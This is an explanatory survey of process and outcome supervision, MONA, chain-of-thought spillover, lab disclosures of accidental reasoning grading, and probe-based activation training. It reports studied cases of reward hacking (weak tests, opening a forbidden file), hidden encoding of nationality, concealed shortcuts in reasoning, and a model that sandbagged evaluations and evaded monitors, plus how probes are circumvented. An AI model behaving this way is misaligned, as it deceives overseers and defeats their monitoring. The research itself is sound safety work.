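*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason mainly from outcome rewards. Its developers tried process reward models early on and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises their reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
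- Using a model as the judge leads to reward hacking, in which training finds ways to get high scores without doing the task well. The judge then needs retraining, which complicates the whole process.

These objections are strongest against a learned judge that supplies rewards throughout a long training run. Lightman and colleagues used their judge only to choose among finished answers, so no model learned to exploit its mistakes through training. R1's success shows that strong mathematical reasoning doesn't require step labels, though better step credit might still have helped.

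R1's developers did reward the reasoning itself for one property, keeping to one language. The reasoning of an earlier version, trained without example solutions, had mixed languages and was hard to read. The reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. This kind of process supervision is easier because a simple rule can check the language of a text without judging whether its steps are correct.

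*GRPO-VPS* (2026) derives step credit from changes in the model's own beliefs as it reasons, without a separately trained judge. With the same GRPO training, this gave higher accuracy than Skywork-o1-prm, a trained process reward model, in language models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It also shortened the reasoning by up to 34%.

### How much information outcome rewards contain

It seems that step labels must contain much more information than one reward for a whole attempt. But Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision, under standard assumptions. They fit a reward to every step so that the rewards in each recorded attempt add up to its total. For any new policy (a rule for choosing actions), the error in its estimated performance is then at most proportional to

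H^(3/2) × √(C log M / n)

where H is the number of steps, M is the number of candidate reward functions, n is the number of attempts, and C measures how well the data cover the new policy's actions. Precisely, C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the recorded attempts do.

Errors in the fitted rewards might cancel. One step could get 0.5 too much and a later step 0.5 too little, leaving the total correct. But if many attempts reach the same situation by different routes, an error that affects only some of those routes will make some of the totals wrong. Fitting the totals therefore limits how much the errors before and after each shared situation can vary between attempts.

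The guarantee is much weaker for a language model that chooses one token at a time. Its situation is the entire text so far, which it can reach in only one way. As Jia and colleagues note, good coverage therefore requires covering whole answers. If a new model is just 1% more likely to choose each token of a particular 1,000-token answer, it is about 21,000 times more likely to write that answer. C must be at least that large, and the bound requires data in proportion to C. Step labels don't solve this problem, because they also provide little information about answers that the data hardly cover.

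The theorem also allows process supervision a large practical advantage. In the bound, a task four times as long takes 64 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. The theorem is compatible with Joshi and colleagues' result that visible steps can save a factor of almost the chain's length, and with the parity experiments, where a few hundred answers contained enough information but gradient training couldn't extract it. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process supervision probably comes from the algorithms, though it is still a real advantage for developers who have to use them.

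Jia and colleagues also proved that the choice of step reward matters. A developer can reward each step by the change in the chance of success, or by the chance of success after the step, which is called the Q-function. Consider two solutions to a problem with an initial chance of 0.5:

| | Chance after each step | Sum of the chances | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks promising but fails | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
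| Looks doubtful but succeeds | 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Adding up the chances of success after each step rewards the failed solution more. The changes in that chance from step to step always add up to the final reward minus the initial chance, so they favour the solution that succeeds. Jia and colleagues showed that using these changes preserves the best policy, while using Q-functions can lead to a much worse one. Adding up the chances also lets a model collect reward by adding safe but useless steps. According to Zhang, PURE counters this by valuing a partial solution by its worst future step instead of the sum of its steps.

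### Process supervision as a safety measure

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued in 2022 that developers should supervise processes for safety as well as performance. A system trained on outcomes will use any method that scores well, including ones its developers don't understand or wouldn't approve of. A system built from steps that people can check relies on those steps being sound. It can also help with questions whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as long-term forecasts and policy decisions. Stuhlmüller and Byun accepted that training on outcomes might produce more capable systems, and worried that whichever approach became established would be hard to replace.

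*Iterated Decomposition* (2023) applied this idea to questions about scientific papers. Developers divided the task into steps, inspected the output of each step, and improved the steps that failed. They always had the correct answers, so the work didn't test the harder case in which nobody knows the answer.

The safety argument depends on people being able to recognise a good step. If a model finds a better method than its overseers know, they will either reject its steps or approve them without a proper check. Rewarding outcomes instead can reinforce a harmful method because it works. As systems get better at finding such methods, it matters more whether a step gets credit for its later consequences.

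### Withholding credit for later consequences

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, removes that credit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step includes all the rewards that follow it:

ordinary credit = reward now + all later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how good the step seems for the future:

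MONA credit = reward now + approval

The model can still make multi-step plans, but training reinforces a step only if the overseer approves of it or it earns an immediate reward.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. If easy tests led to a pass 95% of the time and thorough tests 60% of the time, ordinary training would favour easy tests by 0.35. If the overseer rated thorough tests at 0.8 and easy ones at 0.2, MONA would favour thorough tests by 0.6. In the experiment, the model trained the ordinary way learned to write easy tests, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. The model trained with MONA earned less of that reward but wrote better programs.

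In a second experiment, a model processed loan applications in two steps. It first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based on the summary. The rewards reflected past decisions that were biased by nationality, so a model trained the ordinary way could get more reward by encoding nationality in the summary for use in the second step. MONA removed this incentive because the summary got no credit for the decision's reward. It also prevented a similar two-stage trick in a simple grid world, where an agent could block a camera and then collect extra reward without the overseer seeing.

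MONA's main drawback is that the overseer has to recognise good preparation before seeing its results. A step that looks pointless but would help later gets no credit, so MONA can lose performance that ordinary training would gain. The overseer also must not base approval on what happened afterwards, since that would bring back the credit that MONA removes. And MONA doesn't prevent a model from exploiting the reward within a single step. The experiments were small and the researchers knew which tricks to look for, so they show how the method works but not how much performance a large system would lose by using it.

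### Activations that step labels don't judge

A step label is based only on the text, so it can't favour one internal computation over another if both give every token the same probability. In the hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks, the model's reasoning never acknowledged the demographic signals that changed its decisions. An overseer might find each stated reason true and relevant, and rewarding those reasons could then strengthen the biased computation behind them. Rewarding the answer can also change the reasoning text, making it less reliable evidence of how the model decided.

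*Iterated Decomposition* points out that nobody can verify from a chain of thought that its reasoning was necessary for the answer. A developer can test this by deleting or changing a step and having the model continue. If the answer stays the same when a supposedly decisive step changes, the model may be getting the answer some other way, or it may have noticed the change and corrected it, so the test is not conclusive.

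Developers can make written steps matter more by splitting a task into separate runs of the model, each of which gets only the written results of earlier runs. A later run then can't use information from an earlier run's activations unless it is in the text, but the MONA loan experiment shows that text can carry hidden information too. Each run also has its own hidden computation, which a judge of the written steps doesn't see.

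## How rewards for the answer change the reasoning

A chain of thought helps an overseer only while it shows what the model is doing. Training that directly rewards or penalises the reasoning can make it less revealing. OpenAI therefore proposed in 2025 that a monitor (a person or program that looks for unwanted behaviour) judge only the model's output, without seeing the reasoning. But Drori, Marks and colleagues found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that penalising the output can also change the reasoning, an effect they call feedback spillover.

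### Why a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

Suppose a model writes reasoning c and then an answer y. The probability of the whole text is the probability of c times the probability of y given c, so the logarithms add up:

log π(c, y) = log π(c) + log π(y | c)

Suppose also that the reward is T − P, where T is a task reward for getting the answer right and P is a penalty that depends only on y. For example, P might be 1 if the answer admits to taking a shortcut and 0 otherwise. With ∇ standing for the gradient with respect to the parameters, the policy gradient splits in the same way:

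policy gradient = average of (T − P) ∇log π(c) + average of (T − P) ∇log π(y | c)

The first term makes the reasoning more or less likely, and the second does the same for the answer. P appears in both terms, even though computing it doesn't involve looking at the reasoning.

The first term matters because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Imagine a model that always takes a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file, and always gets the full task reward. Half of its chains of thought mention the shortcut, and a model that has just mentioned it is more likely to mention it again in the answer:

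| | Reasoning mentions the shortcut | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer mentions it | 80% | 10% |
| Task reward | 1 | 1 |
| Average penalty | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average reward | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average advantage | −0.35 | 0.35 |

Training therefore makes the model less likely to mention the shortcut in its reasoning, while using the shortcut still earns the full task reward. If the answer were equally likely to mention the shortcut whether or not the reasoning did, the penalty's effect through this term would average zero.

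The second term could still change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. Suppose a single parameter s gives the model a sigmoid(s) chance of using a certain word in its reasoning and the same chance in its answer, and that using it in one place doesn't affect the other. If s starts at 0, the model uses the word half the time in each place. A penalty of 1 for the word in the answer gives the expected reward a gradient of −0.25 with respect to s. One step at a learning rate of 1 lowers s to −0.25, and the chance of the word falls to 44% in both places. A large model can learn to write differently in its reasoning and its answers, but it doesn't have to do so to avoid the penalty.

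### Blocking the two routes

Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each route. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the first term and keeps it in the second:

average of T ∇log π(c) + average of (T − P) ∇log π(y | c)

In the shortcut example, both kinds of reasoning now get a reward of 1, so training favours neither. But s would still fall in the other example, because that change comes through the second term.

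Daniel Kokotajlo proposed the other remedy, "mind and face", in which one model (the mind) writes the reasoning and a second (the face) writes the answer. Because the two models have separate parameters, making the face less likely to use a word doesn't make the mind less likely to use it. But if the mind's reward still includes the penalty, the mind can learn to write reasoning that leads the face to answers that avoid the penalty. Both remedies are therefore needed to block both routes.

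Reward targeting has a drawback similar to MONA's, since it also withholds credit for a later consequence. If training penalizes rude answers, a chain of thought that works out a polite reply gets no extra credit.

### Three tasks with a penalty on the output

Drori and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen family on three tasks. In each task they penalised one property of the output, then checked the reasoning for the same property without using the result in training. They compared runs with no penalty, with the penalty alone, with each remedy, and with both remedies, and averaged the results over ten runs of each kind.

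In the first task, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle in a terminal and submit its answer by running a Python script. The researchers randomised the correct answer, so the only reliable way to pass was to read it in the script. One version penalised the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script. In another, a language model judged whether the output mentioned reading the script's code.

In the second, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing out the fully expanded derivative. For example, the expanded derivative of (x² − 1)(x² − 4) is 4x³ − 10x, which factors into 2x(2x² − 5). The product rule gives 2x(x² − 4) + 2x(x² − 1), which leads to the same factors without the expanded form. The prompt included worked examples of this method, but the model didn't use it before training.

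In the third, Qwen3-4B answered questions that came with a hint, such as what a professor had said the answer was. The correct answer was again random, so the model could get it reliably only from the hint. The penalty applied when the output mentioned the hint.

| Task | Reasoning with the penalty alone | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal puzzle | Mentioned reading the script less often | Mentions fully recovered, reward stayed high |
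| Factoring | Expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
| Question with a hint | Mentioned the hint much less often | Mentions stayed near the level without a penalty, but reward fell almost to zero |

The terminal task is the clearest case of concealment. The model nearly always submitted the right answer, so it must still have been reading the script. The same reasoning applies to the hints. The factoring result is harder to interpret, because a model that switched to the product rule would not need to write the expanded derivative. The penalty on the answer changed the reasoning there, but the missing text doesn't by itself mean the model was hiding its method.

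The remedies worked in two of the three tasks. On the questions with hints, each remedy alone also preserved mentions of the hints but lowered the reward. Because the reward combines the task score with the penalty, a low reward can come from wrong answers or from right answers that mention the hint.

The researchers had seen the same effect in earlier runs with Qwen3-4B without searching hard for it. The penalties on single words were the first they tried. When a language model judged the output, the trained model often claimed that it couldn't read the script's code while reading it in the same turn. These runs passed the task 11 percentage points less often, on average, than runs without a penalty. That loss may shrink with more training, because one run of 40,000 episodes passed 87% of the time, versus an average of 82.6% for runs of 10,000. In the longer run, the model's reasoning had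 almost stopped mentioning the code.

### Reasoning that the model has to write down

Drori and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of these experiments. The model had to read the script to pass, but it didn't have to write about reading it. Their results are therefore compatible with earlier research in which models did not obscure reasoning they needed to write down to complete the task.

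The policy gradient explains why training tends to preserve reasoning that the model needs. Suppose that in the shortcut example, chains of thought that leave out a step get the right answer only 20% of the time. Their average reward is then 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, while chains that include the step still get 0.2, so training favours including it. But if the model gets better at doing the step silently, and succeeds more than 30% of the time without writing it, leaving it out gets a higher average reward.

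So a model's ability to reason without writing bears on how long its chain of thought will stay informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies monitorability, which is how well a monitor can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour. It uses two indirect measures, how well the model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

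### What developers disclose about their own training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. One of them, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is a recommendation, so some training runs may not follow it. It also addresses only direct grading of the reasoning, since a grader that sees just the answer still produces the P in both terms of the policy gradient.

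Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning has also proved difficult. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines one failure (CoT is short for chain of thought). OpenAI scanned past training runs with a system it had built to detect grading of the reasoning, and found that graders had seen the reasoning during part of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of an attempt at a task).

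OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got a similar monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

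Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It remained concerned about rare statements. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the grade only in those, just 15 in every million trajectories would be penalized. (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without visibly changing the average grade or the monitorability score.

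A weak effect can also add up over a long training run. The comparison of graders was too imprecise to rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of their scores. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the changed scores could have covered up to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI ran experiments in which graders scored the reasoning, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected examples than any released model had. But other properties, such as how often a model mentions a harmful goal, might change at a different rate. Redwood put the chance that the mistake had suppressed such mentions at roughly 3%.

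Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic disclosed a technical error that had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Exposing the reasoning makes direct pressure on it possible, but how much pressure there was depends on whether the reasoning changed the reward.

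Redwood's review warns against focusing only on accidents like these. Spillover from output rewards could plausibly matter more than a small amount of direct grading, because it can occur whenever training penalises an output. Training a new model on an older model's text could also pass on reasoning that is already hard to monitor. If so, even a developer that never grades the reasoning could end up with a less informative chain of thought.

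Monitorability did fall in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning.

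Most of this evidence comes from tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The comparison doesn't identify a cause, because the two models differed in more than their output rewards. OpenAI reported earlier, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully. The decline in Astra is therefore a reason to look for spillover in large models, but it isn't evidence that spillover caused the decline.

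OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. A general score could still miss the loss of one rare kind of statement, as in Redwood's example. Drori and colleagues recommend that developers also test frontier models in environments built to reveal spillover. The developer chooses a task that requires a recognisable behaviour and trains two copies of the model on it, one with a penalty for mentioning the behaviour in the output and one without. The developer then compares how often each copy mentions the behaviour in its reasoning. If both copies complete the task but the penalised one has stopped mentioning the behaviour in its reasoning, the penalty has made that reasoning less informative.

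## Training on activations directly

Activation supervision computes part of a network's loss or reward from its activations. It can therefore distinguish between two networks that produce the same answers and the same written reasoning. But training may change the activations so that a probe no longer detects the unwanted behaviour, even though the behaviour continues.

### Earlier ways to supervise hidden layers

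In 2014, Chen-Yu Lee and colleagues introduced deeply supervised nets, which are image classifiers with extra classifiers on their hidden layers. Each extra classifier predicts the same label as the network's output, and training lowers all the errors together. This gives early layers a stronger training signal than they would get from the output alone. But the only target is still the label, so the method doesn't specify what any hidden unit should represent.

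Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, train hidden units on labels of their own. For example, a network that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray first predicts features a doctor would look for, such as bone spurs, and then computes the grade from those predictions. A doctor who spots a wrong prediction can correct it and see how the grade changes. However, someone has to list the useful concepts in advance and label each one in the training images.

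Interchange intervention training, introduced by Atticus Geiger and colleagues in 2022, trains hidden activations to play a role that the developer specifies. Suppose a network should add three numbers by starting with the first two, and the developer picks a group of hidden units to hold that subtotal. The developer runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), copies the group's activations from the second run into the first, and trains the network to output 12, which is the second run's subtotal of 9 plus the first run's final 3. This turns activation patching into a training target, but the developer has to know the right algorithm beforehand.

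Fel and colleagues' method requires less from the overseer, who only has to name a concept the model should avoid and supply examples of it. The researchers work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the results because it offers partnerships to companies that train large models (*Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*). Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Some of the paper's experiments used only one random seed.

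### The penalised loss

The method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × violation

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The violation can measure either what the output relies on or what the model expresses.

For reliance, the violation is the average square of an attribution score, such as the rate at which the output changes along the concept's direction in the activations. Earlier, a unit with two matching inputs had a loss of zero for any weights that added up to 1. Penalising reliance on the second input changes its loss to

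½ (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² x² + λ w₂²

Now only the weights (1, 0) give a loss of zero. Fel and colleagues proved that all seven of their attribution penalties have this effect on a linear readout of fixed activations if at least one solution with the lowest task loss ignores the concept. If every such solution uses the concept, λ determines how much task performance to give up.

For expression, the violation is based on a probe's score for what the model writes. If q is the score of a text and π is the probability that the model writes it, the average score has this gradient:

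gradient = average of q ∇log π(text) + average of ∇q

The term with ∇log π changes which texts the model samples, and the term with ∇q changes the activations that the probe scores. Suppose a model writes a harmful text half the time, and the probe gives that text a score of 1 and the harmless alternative a score of 0, so the penalty is 0.5. Training can lower the penalty by making the harmful text less likely, which is the intended effect. It can also lower the harmful text's score, and if that score reaches 0, the penalty disappears even though the model writes the text just as often.

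A stop-gradient on the score removes the ∇q term. The score of a given text can still drift, because every update changes the parameters that produce the activations. To prevent this, a developer can compute the score from the activations of a frozen model reading the same text.

### Birds, backgrounds and chest drains

Fel and colleagues first tested reliance penalties by training DINOv2, an open vision model, to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds using 2,066 images. Every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so a model could get every training label right using either the bird or the background. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The researchers reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst.

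To find the background's direction, they showed the model 64 other birds, each on both backgrounds, and averaged the differences in activation. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Penalties on the final layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, averaged over three seeds. Since the training labels were the same, the improvement came from the information in the paired images. The result shows that activation supervision can resolve this ambiguity, but not that it is the only way, since an overseer with such pairs could also train the model to give both pictures the same answer without looking at activations.

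The best direction for detecting a concept can be the wrong one to penalise. Suppose two activations are c + n and n, where c is the concept and n is an unrelated quantity. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which gives exactly c, so its direction is (1, −1). A readout with weights (1, 1) has no sensitivity along that direction, but its output is c + 2n, which still depends on the concept. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is (1, 0), and penalising sensitivity along that direction removes the dependence. In a version of the bird task with a frozen encoder, using this difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for the direction of a trained probe.

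The penalty enforces whatever rule the overseer chooses, sensible or not. Fel and colleagues trained two readouts to recognise chainsaws, one from the saw and the other from the wood being cut. Masking the wood lowered the wood-based readout's score by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it. They could also make a rule conditional, such as recognising a golf ball by the tee when a tee was visible and by the ball otherwise.

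One experiment tested whether a language model could find the unwanted concept by itself when the task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a drain, and in the training data every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain while no other patient did. A sparse autoencoder split a vision model's activations into features. For each feature, a language model looked at the X-rays that activated it most and rated how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue. In one version, the language model's instructions didn't mention drains.

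Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Penalties based on the language model's choices matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases. However, each test group contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The process also wasn't fully automatic, because the researchers took the images for estimating the directions from a pool they had balanced using drain labels.

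### Sycophancy that single examples don't show

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In earlier work, Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy rose when the language model OLMo 3 learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, although almost none of the answers looked sycophantic. Fel and colleagues also found few sycophantic answers when they used a language model as a judge. It flagged fewer than 1% of the examples, and more of the flagged answers were rejected than preferred.

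The likely explanation is a form of subliminal learning. A large model had written the preferred answers and a small one the rejected answers, and the large model was more than ten times as sycophantic. Training on the differences between their answers may have passed on this trait without any single answer showing it.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question, told it that its answer was wrong, and recorded how often it changed the answer. Removing suspicious examples and penalising individual answers both lowered sycophancy, but also lost a similar share of the gains from training, as a lower learning rate would. Penalising how much the model's preference between two answers relied on the sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its original level while preserving the gains on six benchmarks. This worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

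Only the penalty based on gradient times activation worked well. Penalties based on adding noise to the concept or swapping its value between examples had worked on the bird images but did not work well here. The researchers suspect that these penalties work only if the data contains some sign of the behaviour, but did not establish this.

To find where training had changed the model, they also copied blocks of layers from the penalised model into the ordinary one and measured how much of the reduction in sycophancy carried over. Five consecutive blocks just below the penalised layer accounted for about 75% of it, while single blocks above that layer accounted for none. The training signal had changed how the model computed the activations that the penalty measured.

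### A forbidden file

The reward-hacking experiment used a version of Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to reach a target number but was given only a range that contained it. A second file held the exact target, and the instructions prohibited opening it. The model could also succeed without opening the file by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range. Solving the puzzle on the first attempt earned the full reward whether or not the model had opened the file.

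Under ordinary training with GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and the rate of honest solving fell to zero. Fel and colleagues then subtracted from the reward a score based on the activations that best distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones. The model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and the rate of honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98. A score based on a random direction had no such effect. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

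The effect carried over to chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the best move. Without any training on chess, the models trained with an internal score opened that file in at most 0.4% of episodes, compared with 30% for the original model and 99% for the model given ordinary training on Countdown.

These results show that an internal score can discourage a shortcut that earns more reward. The score may not have been necessary here, because opening a file leaves a record, and the comparison didn't include a direct penalty for opening it. Internal scores would be more valuable for behaviour that leaves no such record, but it is also harder to tell whether that behaviour has stopped.

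The original probe's accuracy depended on the ∇q term. When the gradient passed through the probe, accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by the end of training, where chance is 0.5. Without that gradient, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe on the same layer reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. The model had stopped opening the file even when the original probe failed, so the overseer can't use a failed probe to tell whether the behaviour has survived.

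In all these probe tests, the researchers fed the trained models text from the original model. The tests show that the trained models still represented the old forbidden actions in a readable way, but not whether the probes would recognise a new kind of shortcut.

### Harmful answers and a longer run

In another experiment, the reward consisted only of the internal score and a term that kept the model close to its original behaviour. The researchers trained two small models to avoid harmful answers, using either a penalty whose gradient passed through a probe or a reward computed on a frozen copy, and compared the results. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B followed by Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the chance that the original probe scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one.

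| Training | Harmfulness score | Safe questions answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.71 | 98%, 98% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Gradient through the probe | 0.16, 0.19 | 98%, 90% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.01 | 80%, 86% | 0.84, 0.85 |

The frozen copy reduced harmful answers more and preserved the probe, but the model refused more safe questions. To isolate the effect of the gradient, the researchers added a gradient through the probe to a method that didn't otherwise use one. The probe's score dropped by 0.15 to 0.67 on Mistral and by 0.10 to 0.74 on Llama. Each setting had only one seed, but the drop on both models, along with the Countdown result, makes the ∇q term the likely cause.

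Even with the reader frozen, the answers had turned into long moral lectures or strings of refusals after 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The frozen copy rated these answers as harmless. Mistral answered only 40% of safe questions, and Llama 58%. The original probe still worked, so the internal monitor did not show that the answers had become useless.

### Why a blocked concept moves

Fel and colleagues use a simple linear network to explain why the original probe fails. They block one direction completely, as a very strong penalty would, and then let training continue. They call the result "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, whereas training changes the network in whatever way lowers the loss.

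Suppose two hidden units encode a concept's value x by adding x times a vector u to their activations. A linear readout then turns the activations into an output. If the overseer blocks one axis of the activations, a training step changes the encoding by

Δu = −η × (unblocked part of the readout) × (average of error × x)

Let the readout's weights be (1, 1) and the concept's encoding be (0, 0.5), so that the concept adds 0.5x to the output. Let x have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Blocking the second axis removes the concept's contribution, which leaves an error of −0.5x if the output was right before. The average of the error times x is therefore −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the encoding changes by

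−0.1 × (1, 0) × (−0.5) = (0.05, 0)

The old encoding on the blocked axis does not change, because no gradient reaches it. But the concept is now also encoded on the open axis, and the readout uses this new encoding immediately. If the readout's weights stay fixed, about 90% of the lost contribution returns within 22 steps.

The concept returns because it still helps to predict the answer and the readout still has an unblocked direction. Blocking the old encoding more thoroughly wouldn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on how much of it is left. The unblocked direction also carries the features that the model is supposed to use, so blocking it too would remove some of them along with the concept.

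Stopping training early can help if other features are closely related to the concept, because training then uses those features to recover most of the lost performance before it fully restores the concept. In the linear network, if those features explain 90% of the concept's variation, training can recover about 98% of the lost performance while reliance on the concept is only about half its original level. Stopping early has almost no advantage if the other features are unrelated to the concept.

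### Erasure and nonlinear encoding

Training can also satisfy a penalty by erasing the concept from the layer. A penalty on gradient times activation reaches zero if either the readout stops responding to the concept or the activations stop containing it. On the bird images, this penalty merged the activations for land and water backgrounds so that even a new nonlinear probe could no longer tell them apart. The penalty on the gradient alone kept them separate. A stop-gradient on the activation factor prevents the penalty from erasing the concept directly through that factor.

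Erasing a concept prevents a model from using it in unwanted ways, but some models need the concept for other purposes. A language model, for example, has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it, so an overseer would want to change how the model uses that information without removing it.

A concept can also persist in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose c and f are each 1 or −1 at random, and the activations contain f and the product cf but not c itself. Neither activation is correlated with c, so a linear probe does no better than guessing. But their product is cf × f = c. This is the parity problem again, which a later layer with nonlinear units can solve.

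Fel and colleagues saw something similar when they applied LEACE, which removes all linear information about a concept, to a middle layer of the bird classifier. A new linear probe on that layer ranked a water background above a land background only 59% of the time (guessing would give 50%), while a nonlinear probe did so more than 98% of the time. Linear probes could detect the background again within the next two layers.

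### How often to refresh the direction

The direction that represents a concept can change during training, so an overseer may want to recalculate it along the way. On the bird images, penalizing a fixed direction improved accuracy at first, but the encoder then began to represent the background along a new direction. When Fel and colleagues recalculated the direction every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first recalculation and stayed there. When they recalculated it only every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background grew back each time.

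Refreshing the probe too often may encourage nonlinear encoding. The researchers tested this in a small network with nonlinear layers, using a complete block instead of a penalty. With 20 or more steps between refreshes, the concept returned in a form a linear probe could read. With 10 or fewer, the linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe recovered the concept almost perfectly and the network used it as much as before. This was a single run of a toy network, so the step counts don't transfer to other models, but it shows that a refreshed linear probe can find almost nothing while the model still relies on the concept.

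### A checklist for the overseer

Fel and colleagues describe five levels of monitoring, each of which keeps less of the original probe:

| Level | What the overseer runs after training | What it suggests if it works and earlier levels failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The original monitor is still usable |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | The concept has moved to another direction |
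| 3 | A nonlinear probe on the same layer | The concept has a nonlinear encoding |
| 4 | A probe on a different layer | The model represents the concept elsewhere |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The behaviour is visible from outside |

Level 5 provides no information about the trained model's activations. If all the internal probes fail, training may have erased the concept or produced an encoding that none of them can read. The overseer also needs to test behaviour, since the internal probes don't measure whether the model acts on the concept.

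In the sycophancy experiment, the original direction's score for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly fitted linear probe still scored perfectly. The concept had moved slightly, and refitting the probe was enough to detect it. But a change of direction doesn't always break a monitor. On Mistral, the difference-of-means direction for harmfulness rotated by about 50° under the frozen-copy reward, and the original probe still scored 0.84.

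Levels 2 to 4 require new labelled examples, which are easy to get for backgrounds or forbidden files. For deception, perhaps nobody knows which of the trained model's answers are deceptive, in which case the original probe may be the only one available.

### Whether to keep probes out of training

In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argued that overseers need these tools to detect when a model is misbehaving, and that training on a tool teaches the model to defeat it. On this view, developers should train on outputs and use internal measurements only for testing.

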